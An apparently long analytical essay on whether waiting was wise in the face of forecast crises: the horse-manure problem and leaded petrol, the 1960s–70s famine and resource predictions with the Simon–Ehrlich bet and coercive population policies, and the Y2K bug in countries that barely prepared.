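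The evidence about the conference is less tidy. Jefferson (2024), in *Horse Manure Fake News*, found no sign of it and noted that it would have come several years before the first recorded conferences on urban planning. But according to The Attic of Gallimaufry, contemporary accounts do mention a planning meeting at about that time. Some meeting may therefore have taken place, though nobody has produced its minutes, let alone evidence that manure broke it up. The design podcast 99% Invisible once included the crisis and the conference in 99% Invisible's *The Big Crapple*, then revised the article and added a note that some of the details were unsubstantiated. (One stray reference to "the NYC conference" survived the edit.)

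A failed search can't prove that nobody ever wrote the famous sentence, but the despair is also implausible because people in the 1890s could see the replacement coming. Electric streetcars were already running. *Urban Pollution*, a 1970s article in American Heritage, recounts that in 1892 Carroll Wright, the US Commissioner of Labor, argued that electric power was cheaper than horses and better for health and safety. In January 1896 the Italian newspaper *Corriere della Sera* predicted that cars would rid the streets of manure. So several people foresaw the solution, although Davies used the crisis to show that nobody can foresee human creativity.

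### How bad the manure was

The problem is well documented. New York and Brooklyn, which were separate cities until 1898, had between 150,000 and 175,000 horses in 1880. Chicago had about 83,000 in 1900. Nobody took a proper census in London, but Jefferson estimates that it had between 300,000 and 400,000 at the turn of the century. Davies counted about 50,000 for cabs and buses alone.

Jefferson puts a horse's manure at about 50 pounds a day and *SuperFreakonomics* at about 35, but according to American Heritage, the sanitary experts of the early twentieth century mostly settled on 15 to 30, with an average of about 22. At that rate, the horses of New York and Brooklyn produced more than three million pounds a day. Health officials in Rochester, New York, calculated in 1900 that the city's 15,000 horses produced enough manure in a year to cover an acre to a height of 175 feet. Such a calculation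 counts all the manure, much of it produced in stables, and assumes that nobody removed any. The nine-foot forecast would have required the same assumption for fifty years.

For a long time people took manure away because farmers paid for it. In 1803 New York spent about $26,000 on cleaning its streets and earned over $29,000 by selling the manure. As the number of horses rose, the market collapsed, and Morris reports that by the end of the century stable owners had to pay carters to remove it. The glut was worst in summer, when farmers could not leave their crops to collect manure, and piles on vacant lots in New York sometimes reached forty or even sixty feet. A writer on London's horses likewise complained in 1893 that manure people used to sell had become waste to get rid of. Street sweepings also lost value because litter had got mixed into them.

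Houseflies bred in manure and carried disease to food. Morris cites studies that trace outbreaks of typhoid and infant diarrhoea to surges in the fly population. In the late 1890s insurance actuaries found more infectious disease among stable workers and people who lived near stables, though these neighbours were probably also poorer than average. The Hoover article repeats a less trustworthy estimate, made by Harold Bolce in 1908, that 20,000 New Yorkers died each year from diseases related to horse waste. Bolce was campaigning to replace horses with motor vehicles, and reached the number by blaming manure for most of the "maladies that fly in the dust".

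### George Waring's street cleaners

New York tried to clean its streets long before cars were common. In 1866 a group of wealthy reformers and doctors secured a Metropolitan Board of Health, and within four years the city had banned the dumping of garbage and excrement in the streets and made owners responsible for the manure in front of their buildings. In 1871 Tammany Hall, the Democratic Party's political machine, rewrote the city charter and gave sanitation back to the police. Its appointees ignored the job and took a cut of the sweepers' wages, according to a history of the cleanup on HistoryNet. Tammany Hall did not neglect the streets because it expected cars to solve the problem.

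In November 1894, the year of the supposed forecast, voters angry about corruption elected a reform mayor, William Strong. He put George Waring in charge of street cleaning. Waring was a sanitary engineer who had supervised the drainage of Central Park and rebuilt the sewers of Memphis after a yellow fever epidemic. In the first five weeks of 1895, his men removed more snow than the department had in the previous five years, and at lower cost. In March they cleaned the Five Points, a slum whose residents had attacked earlier street cleaners, and the surface of its streets became visible for the first time.

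Each of Waring's sweepers had a two-wheeled cart, a broom, two shovels and a watering can, and wore a white uniform that made idleness easy to spot. The department sorted what it collected and sold what it could, including manure for fertiliser and dead horses for glue. Waring also pushed for laws requiring owners to stable their horses at night instead of leaving them in the street, according to 99% Invisible. By 1897 his teams were sweeping 924 miles of street a day. Waring put the rise in spending at 17 percent and pointed out that spending had risen faster in earlier years.

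Much of the evidence for this success comes from Waring himself and from reporters who enjoyed his company, but before-and-after photographs support it, and other cities copied his methods. Waring lost his job when Tammany won the next election, and he died of yellow fever in 1898 after a government mission to Cuba. His sweepers did nothing about the number of horses or the flies in the stables. In 1908 a critic still called New York's 120,000 horses "an affront to cleanliness".

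The historians Peter Norton and Christopher Wells, whom Brandon Keim interviewed for Nautilus, see manure as a fairly small part of cities' waste problem. Households threw refuse into the gutters, factories dumped waste in rivers and on empty lots, and for most of the late nineteenth century cities had no regular garbage collection. City dwellers of the time praised sanitary engineers as much as they praised any carmaker. New York was already paying for street cleaning in 1803, long before the 1895 start date Keim gives, but Waring's department does seem to have been the first in decades to do it well.

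### Streetcars, asphalt and motor vehicles

Cities first replaced horses in passenger transport. In 1890 New Yorkers took an average of 297 rides each on horsecars, or horse-drawn streetcars. Cable cars and electric trolleys had appeared in the late 1880s, and streetcar companies switched to them quickly because cable and electric power were cheaper than horses. The urban historian Martin Melosi objects that the usual story of cars replacing horses leaves out the several decades when horse travel was declining, private cars were still rare, and most people who rode through a city took an electric streetcar. New York's last horsecar ran in 1917.

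Melosi's correction matters, but streetcars could not have ended the manure problem by themselves. In 1890 about 22,000 horses and mules pulled streetcars in New York and Brooklyn, roughly one-seventh of the number of horses counted there ten years earlier. If the total had grown since then, their share was smaller. Most of the other horses hauled freight, and railways had increased demand for them because they carried goods to and from the stations. Horses did this work until motor trucks replaced them in the 1920s.

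Sewer construction also helped. Crews were tearing up streets to lay modern sewers, so it made sense to rebuild the surface in asphalt, which was smoother than the dirt, gravel or cobbles it replaced. Asphalt was easier to clean and suited cars, but horses slipped on it, and their hooves and cart wheels ground dry manure into dust. Americans bought 4,192 cars in 1900 and 356,000 in 1912, when traffic counts in New York first recorded more cars than horses.

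Norton and Wells argue that the car needed a lot of help. Many city dwellers thought it was dangerous and didn't belong in streets where children played. Car dealers, manufacturers and wealthy owners campaigned to change that view, and popularised the word "jaywalking" to make pedestrians look foolish. By 1929 every state had a petrol tax that paid for roads, and cities later used zoning rules to make businesses provide parking. Morris, who is far more favourable to the car, also says government enabled it with infrastructure and regulations.

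These objections show that the car succeeded with public help, but governments' restraint in regulating street traffic also mattered. No American city banned horses completely, although many closed particular streets to them. Bicycle advocates had also won legal limits on cities' power to decide which traffic could use their streets, and Morris lists those limits among the things that opened the way for private cars. A city with more power might have kept cars out to protect pedestrians or its streetcar companies. Davies is right that the freedom to try a replacement was important, though he leaves out the public works that made the replacement useful.

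### Lead in the petrol

The car's supporters expected it to be clean. *Scientific American* said that replacing horses would benefit public health "to an almost incalculable degree". *American Heritage* calls this optimism extremely short-sighted, because smog later became a serious hazard in cities such as Los Angeles. Morris replies that a modern car probably does far less environmental harm per mile than a horse did, and that the total harm from cars is large only because people travel so much more. That may well be true of modern cars, but for about half a century most American cars also put lead into the air.

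In 1921 researchers at General Motors found that the compound tetraethyl lead stopped engine "knock", in which fuel burns unevenly and wastes power. It went on sale in 1923. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and in October 1924 five workers died and dozens fell ill at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that was making the additive. New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol. The Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive, suspended sales.

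The US Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, called a conference on leaded petrol in Washington in May 1925. Industry speakers argued that the lead additive was essential to progress and saving fuel. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, thought exhaust was a greater danger than the deaths in the factories. He predicted that poisoning from it would develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading expert on industrial poisons, also opposed the additive and urged chemists to look for a substitute. General Motors' own researchers had already shown that alcohol could reduce engine knock.

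Cumming appointed a committee of experts, who had about seven months to investigate. They examined 252 men in Ohio, mostly drivers and garage workers, some of whom had been exposed to leaded petrol. The committee reported in January 1926 that it found no good grounds for prohibiting the fuel, provided that companies made and handled it under suitable rules. It also warned that wider use might create different conditions, that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and that the government should continue the research at public expense.

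This was officially a decision to wait and observe, but Congress did not pay for the studies. For the next four decades the main authority on lead and health was Robert Kehoe, the Ethyl Corporation's medical adviser, who ran an industry-funded laboratory. Kehoe held that some lead in the body was natural and that small amounts should be presumed harmless until someone proved otherwise. Few other people had the money or access to try. In 1959 the Public Health Service agreed to let companies put more lead in petrol, while its advisers regretted that nobody had carried out the research recommended in 1926.

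The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had been measuring lead to work out the age of the Earth. He argued in 1965 that Americans carried far more lead than was natural. In the 1970s the new Environmental Protection Agency began to phase out leaded petrol, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to meet limits on other pollutants. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

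The average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, mainly because lead was removed from petrol and food cans. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or 2.6 points each on average. The total is approximate because they reconstructed past exposure from petrol sales and blood surveys, and it depends on how much they assumed each unit of lead lowers IQ. But many studies have found that lead harms children's brains, and removing it from petrol does not reverse the harm already done.

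Collingridge's view that nobody could have foreseen the trouble with leaded petrol was fair for 1908 but not for 1925. By then experts had publicly described the danger. The fuel had been on sale for only two years, and its maker had already stopped selling it. A ban would have reduced engine performance somewhat or made drivers pay for another additive. Fifty years later, refineries and engines all over the world were designed for leaded petrol, and removing the lead took decades.

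### Which decisions to hold back worked

Cities were right not to get rid of their horses. A city that banned them in 1894 could not have replaced most of them, and an epidemic among horses in 1872 had already shown how much harm a shortage could cause. The disease killed about 5 percent of urban horses in the north-eastern United States and left many others too weak to work. Food prices soared, goods piled up at the docks, and fire ravaged central Boston because there weren't enough healthy horses to pull the fire engines. Waiting for better vehicles avoided that kind of damage, and by the 1890s people had good evidence that they were coming.

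The case does not support leaving the manure in the street, which was a different decision. Waring cleaned the streets with brooms, carts and a payroll that politicians could not plunder, all of which New York could have had decades earlier. Cleaning the streets later could not undo the deaths of infants from diarrhoea. Nobody can say how many lives earlier cleaning would have saved, since manure was only one of several sources of infection. Still, New York mostly got dirtier in the 1870s and 1880s, when it waited for a new technology without cleaning up in the meantime.

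Horses were replaced partly because their owners paid for many of their disadvantages, including feed, stabling and eventually manure removal. A streetcar company or a haulier therefore had reason to switch even if it cared nothing for public health. Buyers of leaded petrol had no such reason, because their engines ran more smoothly and the lead went into the air that other people's children breathed.

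## The famines and shortages predicted in the 1960s and 1970s

The famine forecasts of the late 1960s were published with names and dates, unlike the manure forecast, which nobody has found. The Montreal Gazette's *American Scientist Sees Millions Dying of Hunger* (1967) reported that Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, expected hundreds of millions of people to starve between 1970 and 1985 despite any emergency programmes. He wanted the United States to stop shipping food to countries he thought hopeless, such as India, and keep it for countries it might save.

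Ehrlich (1968) repeated the forecast in *The Population Bomb*, a paperback that sold more than two million copies, according to The Conversation's *A long fuse*. The first edition predicted famines in the 1970s, and later editions added the 1980s (Cambridge University Press, 2017). The revised edition predicted that at least ten million people, most of them children, would starve in each year of the 1970s, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. It called for population control "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail".

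In *Famine 1975!* (1967), the agronomist William Paddock and the retired diplomat Paul Paddock predicted that from 1975 American grain would no longer cover the needs of hungry countries. They proposed a system of triage in which Pakistan and Tunisia would receive food, but India, Egypt and Haiti would not because the Paddocks judged them beyond saving.

Other forecasters feared that metals would run out. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome (an international group of businesspeople, officials and scientists), calculated that known copper reserves would last 36 years at the current rate of use, and 21 years if use kept growing. The figures for tin were 17 and 15 years.

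The famine forecasters had some evidence. Harvests failed in 1965 and 1966, food per person fell by 2 percent worldwide in 1966, and the United States shipped a quarter of its wheat crop to India. But experts disagreed about what would follow, and in 1968 Orville Freeman, the US Secretary of Agriculture, published *World Without Hunger*.

### Famine deaths and food per person

The middle estimates in Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) add up to fewer than five million famine deaths in the 1970s and 1980s combined. The worst famines were in Cambodia, Bangladesh and Ethiopia. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* puts famine deaths at about 130 million between 1870 and 1970 and fewer than 9 million between 1970 and 2022, though it warns that deaths have recently been rising again.

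Ehrlich was predicting something broader than these totals measure. He noted that starving people usually die of a disease that takes hold as they weaken, and many such deaths happen outside any famine. He cited one estimate that 10 to 20 million people were already starving to death every year. On that broad count, ten million a year was not an extreme figure. But he also forecast a rising death rate, and the world's death rate fell by roughly a quarter between the late 1960s and 1990.

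Food supplies grew faster than population. *Prospects for food and nutrition*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives a world average of 2,358 kilocalories per person a day in the mid-1960s, 2,655 in the mid-1980s and 2,803 in the late 1990s. In the mid-1960s, 57 percent of people lived in countries that averaged less than 2,200. By the late 1990s, only 10 percent did. South Asia's average fell slightly, from 2,017 to 1,986 in the mid-1970s, before rising, and sub-Saharan Africa outside Nigeria made almost no progress in thirty years. The number of undernourished people probably didn't fall much, because the population of the developing countries doubled.

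Ehrlich attributed famine mainly to too many people for the available food, which was a mistake even where famine did occur. During the Bangladesh famine of 1974, food per person had not fallen significantly. Floods led traders and households to expect a shortage, so they bought and hoarded rice, and the poor could not afford the new price. Most of the century's great famines involved war or a government that took food from its own people, so changes in politics, as well as in farming, explain a good deal of their decline.

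### Who paid for the Green Revolution

World cereal production has grown 3.5-fold since 1961, while population has grown 2.6-fold, according to Our World in Data's *Global cereal production has grown much faster than population*. Most of the increase came from higher yields rather than more land. Traditional wheat and rice plants grow tall and topple over when heavily fertilised, so breeders crossed them with dwarf varieties, whose short stems can hold up a heavier head of grain. The Green Revolution was the spread of these new varieties, along with the fertiliser and irrigation they need.

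The Green Revolution was a public and charitable project from the start. The Rockefeller Foundation and the Mexican government began work on wheat in Mexico in 1943, and the plant scientist Norman Borlaug joined them the next year. In 1960 the Ford and Rockefeller Foundations and the Philippine government set up a rice institute in the Philippines. India imported 18,000 tonnes of Mexican wheat seed in 1966. Its government guaranteed farmers a minimum price, subsidised fertiliser and built canals, and the wheat harvest roughly doubled between 1965 and 1971. President Lyndon Johnson released American wheat to India in small instalments to press its government to invest in farming and family planning.

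Private firms sold fertiliser, and many Indian farmers sank their own wells. But companies had little reason to breed better wheat and rice. Farmers can save grain from one harvest and sow it the next year, so the developer of a better variety earns money from the first sale but nothing as the variety spreads.

The economists Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin estimated in 2003 that without the new crop varieties, people in developing countries would have had 13 to 14 percent fewer calories in 2000. The estimate comes from a model, but regional differences support it. Breeders did much less for African crops such as cassava and millet until the 1980s, and food per person stagnated in Africa.

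Ehrlich knew about the new seeds. He wrote that even their supporters expected them to hold off food shortages for only a decade or two, and in 1970 Borlaug himself estimated three decades. Both men thought population growth had to slow in the meantime.

Governments also prevented famine directly. When drought struck the Indian state of Maharashtra in 1972–73, the state government employed up to five million people on public works so that families with no harvest could still buy food. The economist Jean Drèze concluded that mortality rose marginally, if at all, while the demographers Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna put the excess deaths at 130,000. India already had famine codes, written decades earlier under British rule, which listed the signs of distress that should prompt officials to start such relief. Such codes are an example of a trigger in the sense used earlier.

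### Falling fertility

World fertility had begun to fall when Ehrlich saw "no sign" that poor countries were moving towards smaller families. It fell from about 5.3 births per woman in 1963 to 3.3 in 1990 and 2.2 in 2026, according to StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World*.

Parents had fewer children as more children survived, girls stayed in school and families moved to cities, where children cost more and earn less. Contraception made it easier to limit births, and governments often supplied it. The clearest evidence comes from Matlab in Bangladesh, where from 1977 health workers took free contraceptives door to door in about half of 141 villages. By 1982 fertility was about 15 percent lower in those villages than in the others. Voluntary programmes help, but they explain only part of the decline. Brazil's fertility fell from about six births per woman in 1960 to about three in 1990,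 although the country never had a national policy to limit births.

Population still kept growing, because the many children of the 1950s and 1960s grew up and had children themselves. There were about 3.5 billion people when Ehrlich wrote and 8.2 billion in 2024, when the United Nations (2024) projected a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. bne IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* describes a 2026 study by Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick that projects a much earlier peak, of about 9 billion around 2056. Ehrlich correctly predicted decades of further growth, but the mass death he expected to follow did not happen.

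### Metals and the Simon–Ehrlich bet

The *Limits to Growth* figures for copper and tin used known reserves, meaning deposits that companies have found and can mine at a profit. Reserves grow when the price rises, because poorer ores become worth mining and exploration becomes more profitable. Buyers also use less or switch to other materials, as telephone companies did when they replaced copper cable with glass fibre. The economist Julian Simon thought this process would keep raw materials from becoming scarcer in the long run, and offered to bet on it.

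Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) describes the terms of the bet. Simon let Ehrlich choose the materials, and Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. They put $200 on each, $1,000 in all, and compared their inflation-adjusted prices in September 1980 and September 1990. If the total price rose, Simon would pay Ehrlich the difference, and if it fell, Ehrlich would pay Simon. The price of copper fell by about 24 percent, which counted for $48 in Simon's favour.

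All five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.07. That sum makes sense only in 1990 dollars. Inflation had raised the original $1,000 to about $1,580 by then, so the basket lost about 36 percent of its real value. Many accounts give the loss as 58 percent, which is too large to fit the price changes of the individual metals.

Simon was lucky in the decade the bet covered. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill*, ran the same bet over all 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 percent of them. The actual period, 1980–1990, was among his 15 worst, and 1998–2008 was his best. The Adam Smith Institute's *A little detail about the Simon Ehrlich bet* attributes the fall in copper's price to a new extraction method, the kind of advance Simon had in mind. But tin's price collapsed in 1985 when a council of governments that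 had been supporting it ran out of money.

The result also depends on how prices are measured. Our World in Data scored each metal separately by calendar decade and found an even split. Human Progress' *Luck or insight* measured prices in hours of work and found that the work time needed to buy one basket of the metals in 1900 now buys 4.86. Wages have risen much since 1900, so that result reflects workers' incomes more than the metals' scarcity.

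Kiel and colleagues rightly conclude that nobody should use the bet to argue against conservation, but their own count is weak evidence of growing scarcity. Ehrlich's average gain of 12.8 percent per decade is partly due to price swings. A price that doubles and then halves ends where it started, yet its two changes, plus 100 percent and minus 50 percent, average plus 25 percent. Prices over the whole period are much better evidence for Simon than his winning the bet. They show no strong trend for the five metals, although the world now mines 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900 and 250 times as much nickel.

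Ehrlich was unmoved. According to Donella Meadows, lead author of *The Limits to Growth*, he compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says all is well as he passes the tenth floor. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered a long list of new bets. Simon refused them because, according to *Truth Serum*, he thought they did not measure human welfare.

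### Sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China

India had run a family planning programme since 1952, and American officials were pressing it to do more before Ehrlich published anything on the subject. Bunk, a history site, therefore overstates the influence of *The Population Bomb* when it introduces an account of the book with the claim that it "triggered a wave of repression around the world". But Ehrlich did argue for force in a later chapter, where he discusses an Indian proposal to sterilise every man with three or more children, regrets that Washington did not push for it, and calls the idea "coercion in a good cause".

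Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency in June 1975 and suspended civil liberties. State governments then set sterilisation quotas. Officials withheld wages, licences and ration cards from men who refused, and in some places the police rounded men up. Doctors sterilised 8.3 million people in the year to March 1977, about three times as many as the year before, and three quarters of them were men. The Shah Commission, an official inquiry, later counted 1,774 deaths linked to the operations. Gandhi lost the election of March 1977, and sterilisations dropped below a million the following year because the campaign had discredited family planning. India's fertility fell gradually both before and after the emergency.

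China's one-child policy is more directly linked to the forecasts. According to the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, the missile scientist Song Jian learned in Europe about population models inspired by the Club of Rome's work and built his own. In his model, China's population would pass four billion within a century if women kept having three children each. Song's projections helped persuade the leadership to adopt a nationwide one-child limit in 1980.

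Most of the fall had happened by then. Chinese women had about 5.8 children each in 1970 and about 2.7 by the end of the decade. The government had been running a "later, longer, fewer" campaign for later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children, so the problem did not fade by itself. The sociologist Martin Whyte and colleagues argued in 2015 that this campaign was itself often coercive, with officials pressing women into sterilisations and abortions, and rejected the government's claim that the one-child policy had prevented 400 million births. Thailand's fertility fell from above five to about two between 1970 and 1990 under a largely voluntary programme, which suggests that China's would have kept falling without the one-child policy.

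In 1983, Chinese doctors performed more than 20 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions. Many parents who could have only one child wanted a son, and by the mid-2000s there were about 120 boys for every 100 girls at birth, compared with a normal ratio of about 105. Fertility had dropped below replacement level in the early 1990s, but the government kept the one-child policy until the end of 2015. Local governments had come to depend on the fines, and a large bureaucracy had come to depend on the jobs the policy provided.

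### What a government that waited would have got right

A government that ignored the forecasts about metals would have lost very little, because higher prices gave miners and manufacturers their own reasons to respond. It would also have been right to avoid coercion. Births are easy to count, so a government that doubted Ehrlich in 1968 could have watched fertility for ten years and seen it fall. Most of the irreversible harm came from acting, since few of the men sterilised in 1976 could have had the operation reversed. Following the Paddocks' advice to abandon India would have been worse still. India was a few years from doubling its wheat harvest, but some of the people cut off from American grain would have died before then.

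Waiting would have been a bad policy for crop research. The seed that India planted in 1966 came from a programme that was already 23 years old. If Mexico and the Rockefeller Foundation had put off the work until famine warnings were widespread, the seed would have arrived around 1990. Famine relief also has to be prepared in advance, because a state that starts to organise public works when people are already starving is too late for many of them.

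These efforts don't prove that Ehrlich's warning worked. Most of them began before his book, and he had written that the famines would come despite any crash programme. In a 2009 retrospective, he and Anne Ehrlich admitted that the book had underestimated the Green Revolution. The people who funded the seed had a much vaguer worry, that poor countries would go hungry unless their farms improved. They didn't need to know when a famine would come, and better wheat would have been worth having even without the threat of one.

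## The year 2000 computer problem in countries that barely prepared

The year 2000 problem, also called Y2K or the millennium bug, was a fault in computer programs that stored years as two digits. Programmers in the 1950s and 1960s wrote "65" for 1965 because computer memory was expensive. In 1999, a program that worked out ages by subtraction would correctly calculate the age of someone born in 1965 as 99 − 65 = 34. In 2000, it would calculate 00 − 65 = −65. It might then stop, reject the record, or ignore the minus sign and treat a 35-year-old as a pensioner. Some systems would also fail to recognise 29 February 2000, according to the National Audit Office's *The Millennium Threat* (1999).

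Programmers had expected the problem to disappear as organisations replaced their computers, according to the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, but some of the replacements had the same fault. Ross Anderson, later a computer security researcher at Cambridge, was working for a British bank in 1986 when it began installing new accounting software that used two-digit years. His boss warned that the software would start to fail in 1999. The directors had already approved the plan and refused to change it, so the boss resigned. The bank eventually had to spend a fortune on repairs, as Anderson recalled in *The Millennium Bug* (1999).

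By the late 1990s newspapers were warning of blackouts, dry taps and vanished bank records, according to the computer scientist Martyn Thomas's *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017). The economist Edward Yardeni's *Year 2000 Recession?* (1998) warned of a possible global recession as severe as that of 1973–74. Much of the alarm concerned embedded chips, at least 30 billion small processors inside lifts, power stations and medical equipment. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American government's preparations, said in the US Department of State interview *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000) that he had asked manufacturers, power companies and telephone companies how many chips were at risk, and nobody knew.

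The US Department of Commerce's *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* estimates that the United States spent about $100 billion on the problem, or $365 per resident. The federal government's share was about $8.5 billion. Koskinen thought the world had spent about $200 billion, but other estimates went as high as $500 billion. Britain's central government spent £380 million, according to Hansard's *Millennium bug*. Thomas's briefing *Year 2000* gives forecasts for the whole British economy ranging from £10 billion to £31 billion. All these totals are rough, partly because many organisations used the occasion to buy computers they would have needed within a few years anyway.

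### Italy, Russia and South Korea

Italy was the standard example of neglect. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. The Australian economist John Quiggin wrote in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that Italian organisations repaired only critical systems, and that most advocates of Y2K work thought they were doing even that badly. The British body Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. The US State Department issued a travel advisory for Russia and three of its neighbours, and let non-essential embassy staff go home.

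Anderson's contacts told him that companies in South Korea and the Czech Republic were doing nothing, while similar British companies such as BT and Unilever were spending hundreds of millions of pounds. The companies used similar equipment, so Anderson concluded that "they could not both be right". The public also expected more trouble in the countries that seemed unprepared. In a December poll by Ipsos (1999), 16 percent of urban Russians with an opinion, 12 percent of South Koreans and 10 percent of Italians expected serious, widespread disruption, compared with 4 percent of Britons and 2 percent of Americans.

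None of these countries suffered serious disruption. The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), lists hundreds of faults around the world, nearly all of them small. The table gives some examples. The committee could not check each one or be sure that Y2K had caused it.

| Country | Reported failures |
|---|---|
| Italy | Court computers failed in Naples and Venice, and one in Bari erased its data for 1999; about 20 small towns had minor faults |
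| Russia | A boiler pump failed and 8,900 people in the far east lost their heating; telephone switches failed in two places |
| South Korea | An apartment building lost heat and hot water; a court issued summonses dated 1900 |
| United States | A ground station for spy satellites failed; $50 million in Medicare payments arrived a day late; 800 slot machines shut down in Delaware |
| Britain | About 5 percent of private firms had computer failures; some birth certificates carried the date 1900 |

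The differences in how much countries prepared were close to a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than a researcher determine which groups receive a treatment. Quiggin concluded from them that organisations had wasted most of the money they spent specifically on Y2K. He was already a sceptic before 2000, so he was not relying on hindsight.

Small firms and schools are better evidence for Quiggin's argument than Italy is, because they can be compared with larger organisations in the same country. American officials had worried about the country's 23 million small businesses, many of which were not ready, according to surveys. Few reported trouble in January. The President's Council, which Koskinen chaired, explained that firms rarely report problems they can fix quickly. Quiggin replied that this amounted to admitting that most small firms had successfully used "fix on failure",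 waiting for a system to break and then repairing it.

Anderson had reached a similar conclusion three weeks before the date. Cambridge University had surveyed its hundred or so departments and institutes, which treated patients, ran particle accelerators and kept frozen specimens. Most of the equipment was fine. Much of the rest needed only a manual change of date, and suppliers had provided patches for the expensive machines. The university had replaced a few systems that nobody could patch, including scintillation counters (which measure radiation) and electronic door locks. But Anderson found that none of these would have caused a catastrophe if it had failed without warning. A locksmith could fit an ordinary metal lock in half an hour. (One department had also asked for a new microwave oven.)

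### Did the unprepared benefit from other people's work?

Countries that started late benefited from the work done elsewhere, so Italy's quiet New Year does not show that this work was unnecessary. Early on, engineers feared that lifts would stop, and spent about a year testing them before concluding that they were safe. Anyone who started in 1999 could skip those tests. By the middle of that year, the American chemical industry and the Environmental Protection Agency had published a list of the few systems in a chemical plant that needed attention. Many software companies also supplied free patches.

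Repairs also became much cheaper. In 1996, repairing a large business program cost $1 to $2 per line of code, but automated tools later cut this to a few cents, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up under the United Nations. Repairing 300,000 lines could have cost a company at least $300,000 in 1996 but $9,000 three years later, at three cents a line. Multinational companies also repaired systems abroad. Motorola helped its Asian suppliers find faults and paid for extra support for paging and radio networks in Italy, according to the press report *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*.

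Quiggin replied that if safety required people to check vast numbers of individual devices, information from America could not have replaced those checks. He added that if copying others worked so well, Australia should have done it too. The first reply is a good argument against the most alarming accounts of the problem. The second is right for a single country, but not every country could have copied others, because somebody had to test the lifts and write the patches.

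Unprepared countries may also have avoided trouble because they had fewer computers to go wrong. Koskinen pointed out that power stations and telephone exchanges in many developing countries still used analogue controls, which had no date to misread. Quiggin accepted this explanation for very poor countries but called it absurd for Italy. He added that the standard account predicted the worst trouble in countries with old mainframe computers, not in those with the newest technology. The Cooperation Center's figures also suggest that computer use does not explain everything, because its spending index ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria even after adjusting for the number of automated systems in each country. Part of that gap reflects later, cheaper repairs.

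Under-reporting also made the unprepared countries look better than they were. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents on the Cooperation Center's official website even though reliable news services had found some. According to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said that many people abroad had been too embarrassed to mention their problems. But people could not have hidden a national blackout the way they could a broken payroll program, so under-reporting does not undermine Quiggin's main point that the unprepared countries avoided disaster.

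Preparation may still have reduced small failures. More than 15 percent of France's small businesses had faults, according to the Senate committee, compared with about 5 percent of private firms in Britain, which had spent heavily. This is only weak evidence, because the surveys covered different kinds of firm and may have counted failures differently.

The market research company IDC interviewed 10,000 companies in 17 countries and estimated that the world had overspent by $66–76 billion, according to Accountancy Age's *World has massively overspent on millennium bug ‘hype tax’, claim researchers*. IDC put total spending at $320 billion, so even this critical estimate implies that about three quarters of the money was not wasted. The estimate also relies on Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam to show what would have happened elsewhere. Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald that the head of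 New Zealand's Y2K commission objected that those economies depended much less on technology.

### Failures in Sheffield and at the Pentagon

The worst documented failure in Britain occurred at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield. Its computer combined blood test results with the mother's age to estimate the chance that a baby would have Down's syndrome. From 4 January 2000 it miscalculated ages, and 150 women were told that their risk was low when it was high. Four of them had babies with Down's syndrome, and two others decided late in pregnancy to have abortions, according to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*.

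Staff noticed that the results looked odd but assumed that the mix of women had changed. Nobody found the fault until 24 May. Fixing a system when it fails requires someone to notice the failure, and this program kept producing plausible numbers. By the time it was corrected in May, the months in which the women would have had further tests had passed.

The American satellite failure was easier to detect. The ground station stopped working properly shortly after midnight Greenwich Mean Time, and the outage lasted a few days, according to The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise*. The failure was at the Department of Defense, which had received $1.1 billion in emergency Y2K money, so heavy spending did not guarantee success. Some repairs caused new faults. In Milwaukee, the telephone company had to reprint the government section of its directory because its Y2K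 update had filled the listings with errors.

### Who needed to act before the date

Some organisations clearly needed to act in advance. Koskinen believed that without the work of the previous two years, the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January and payroll systems would have broken down. Los Angeles County estimated that about 60 percent of its computer systems would have stopped. In *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*, a manager at the supermarket chain Sainsbury's told Computer Weekly that its tills and parts of its supply chain would have stopped working.

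These people were defending their own spending, but the sceptics mostly agreed with them about large, essential systems. Anderson knew from his work with banks and stock markets that some could not trade without their computers and might take far too long to repair them. Quiggin wanted vigorous repairs to "mission-critical" systems, which an organisation cannot run without, and he repeated this view 25 years later in *Y2K*. He disagreed with Koskinen mainly over how many other systems deserved the same treatment.

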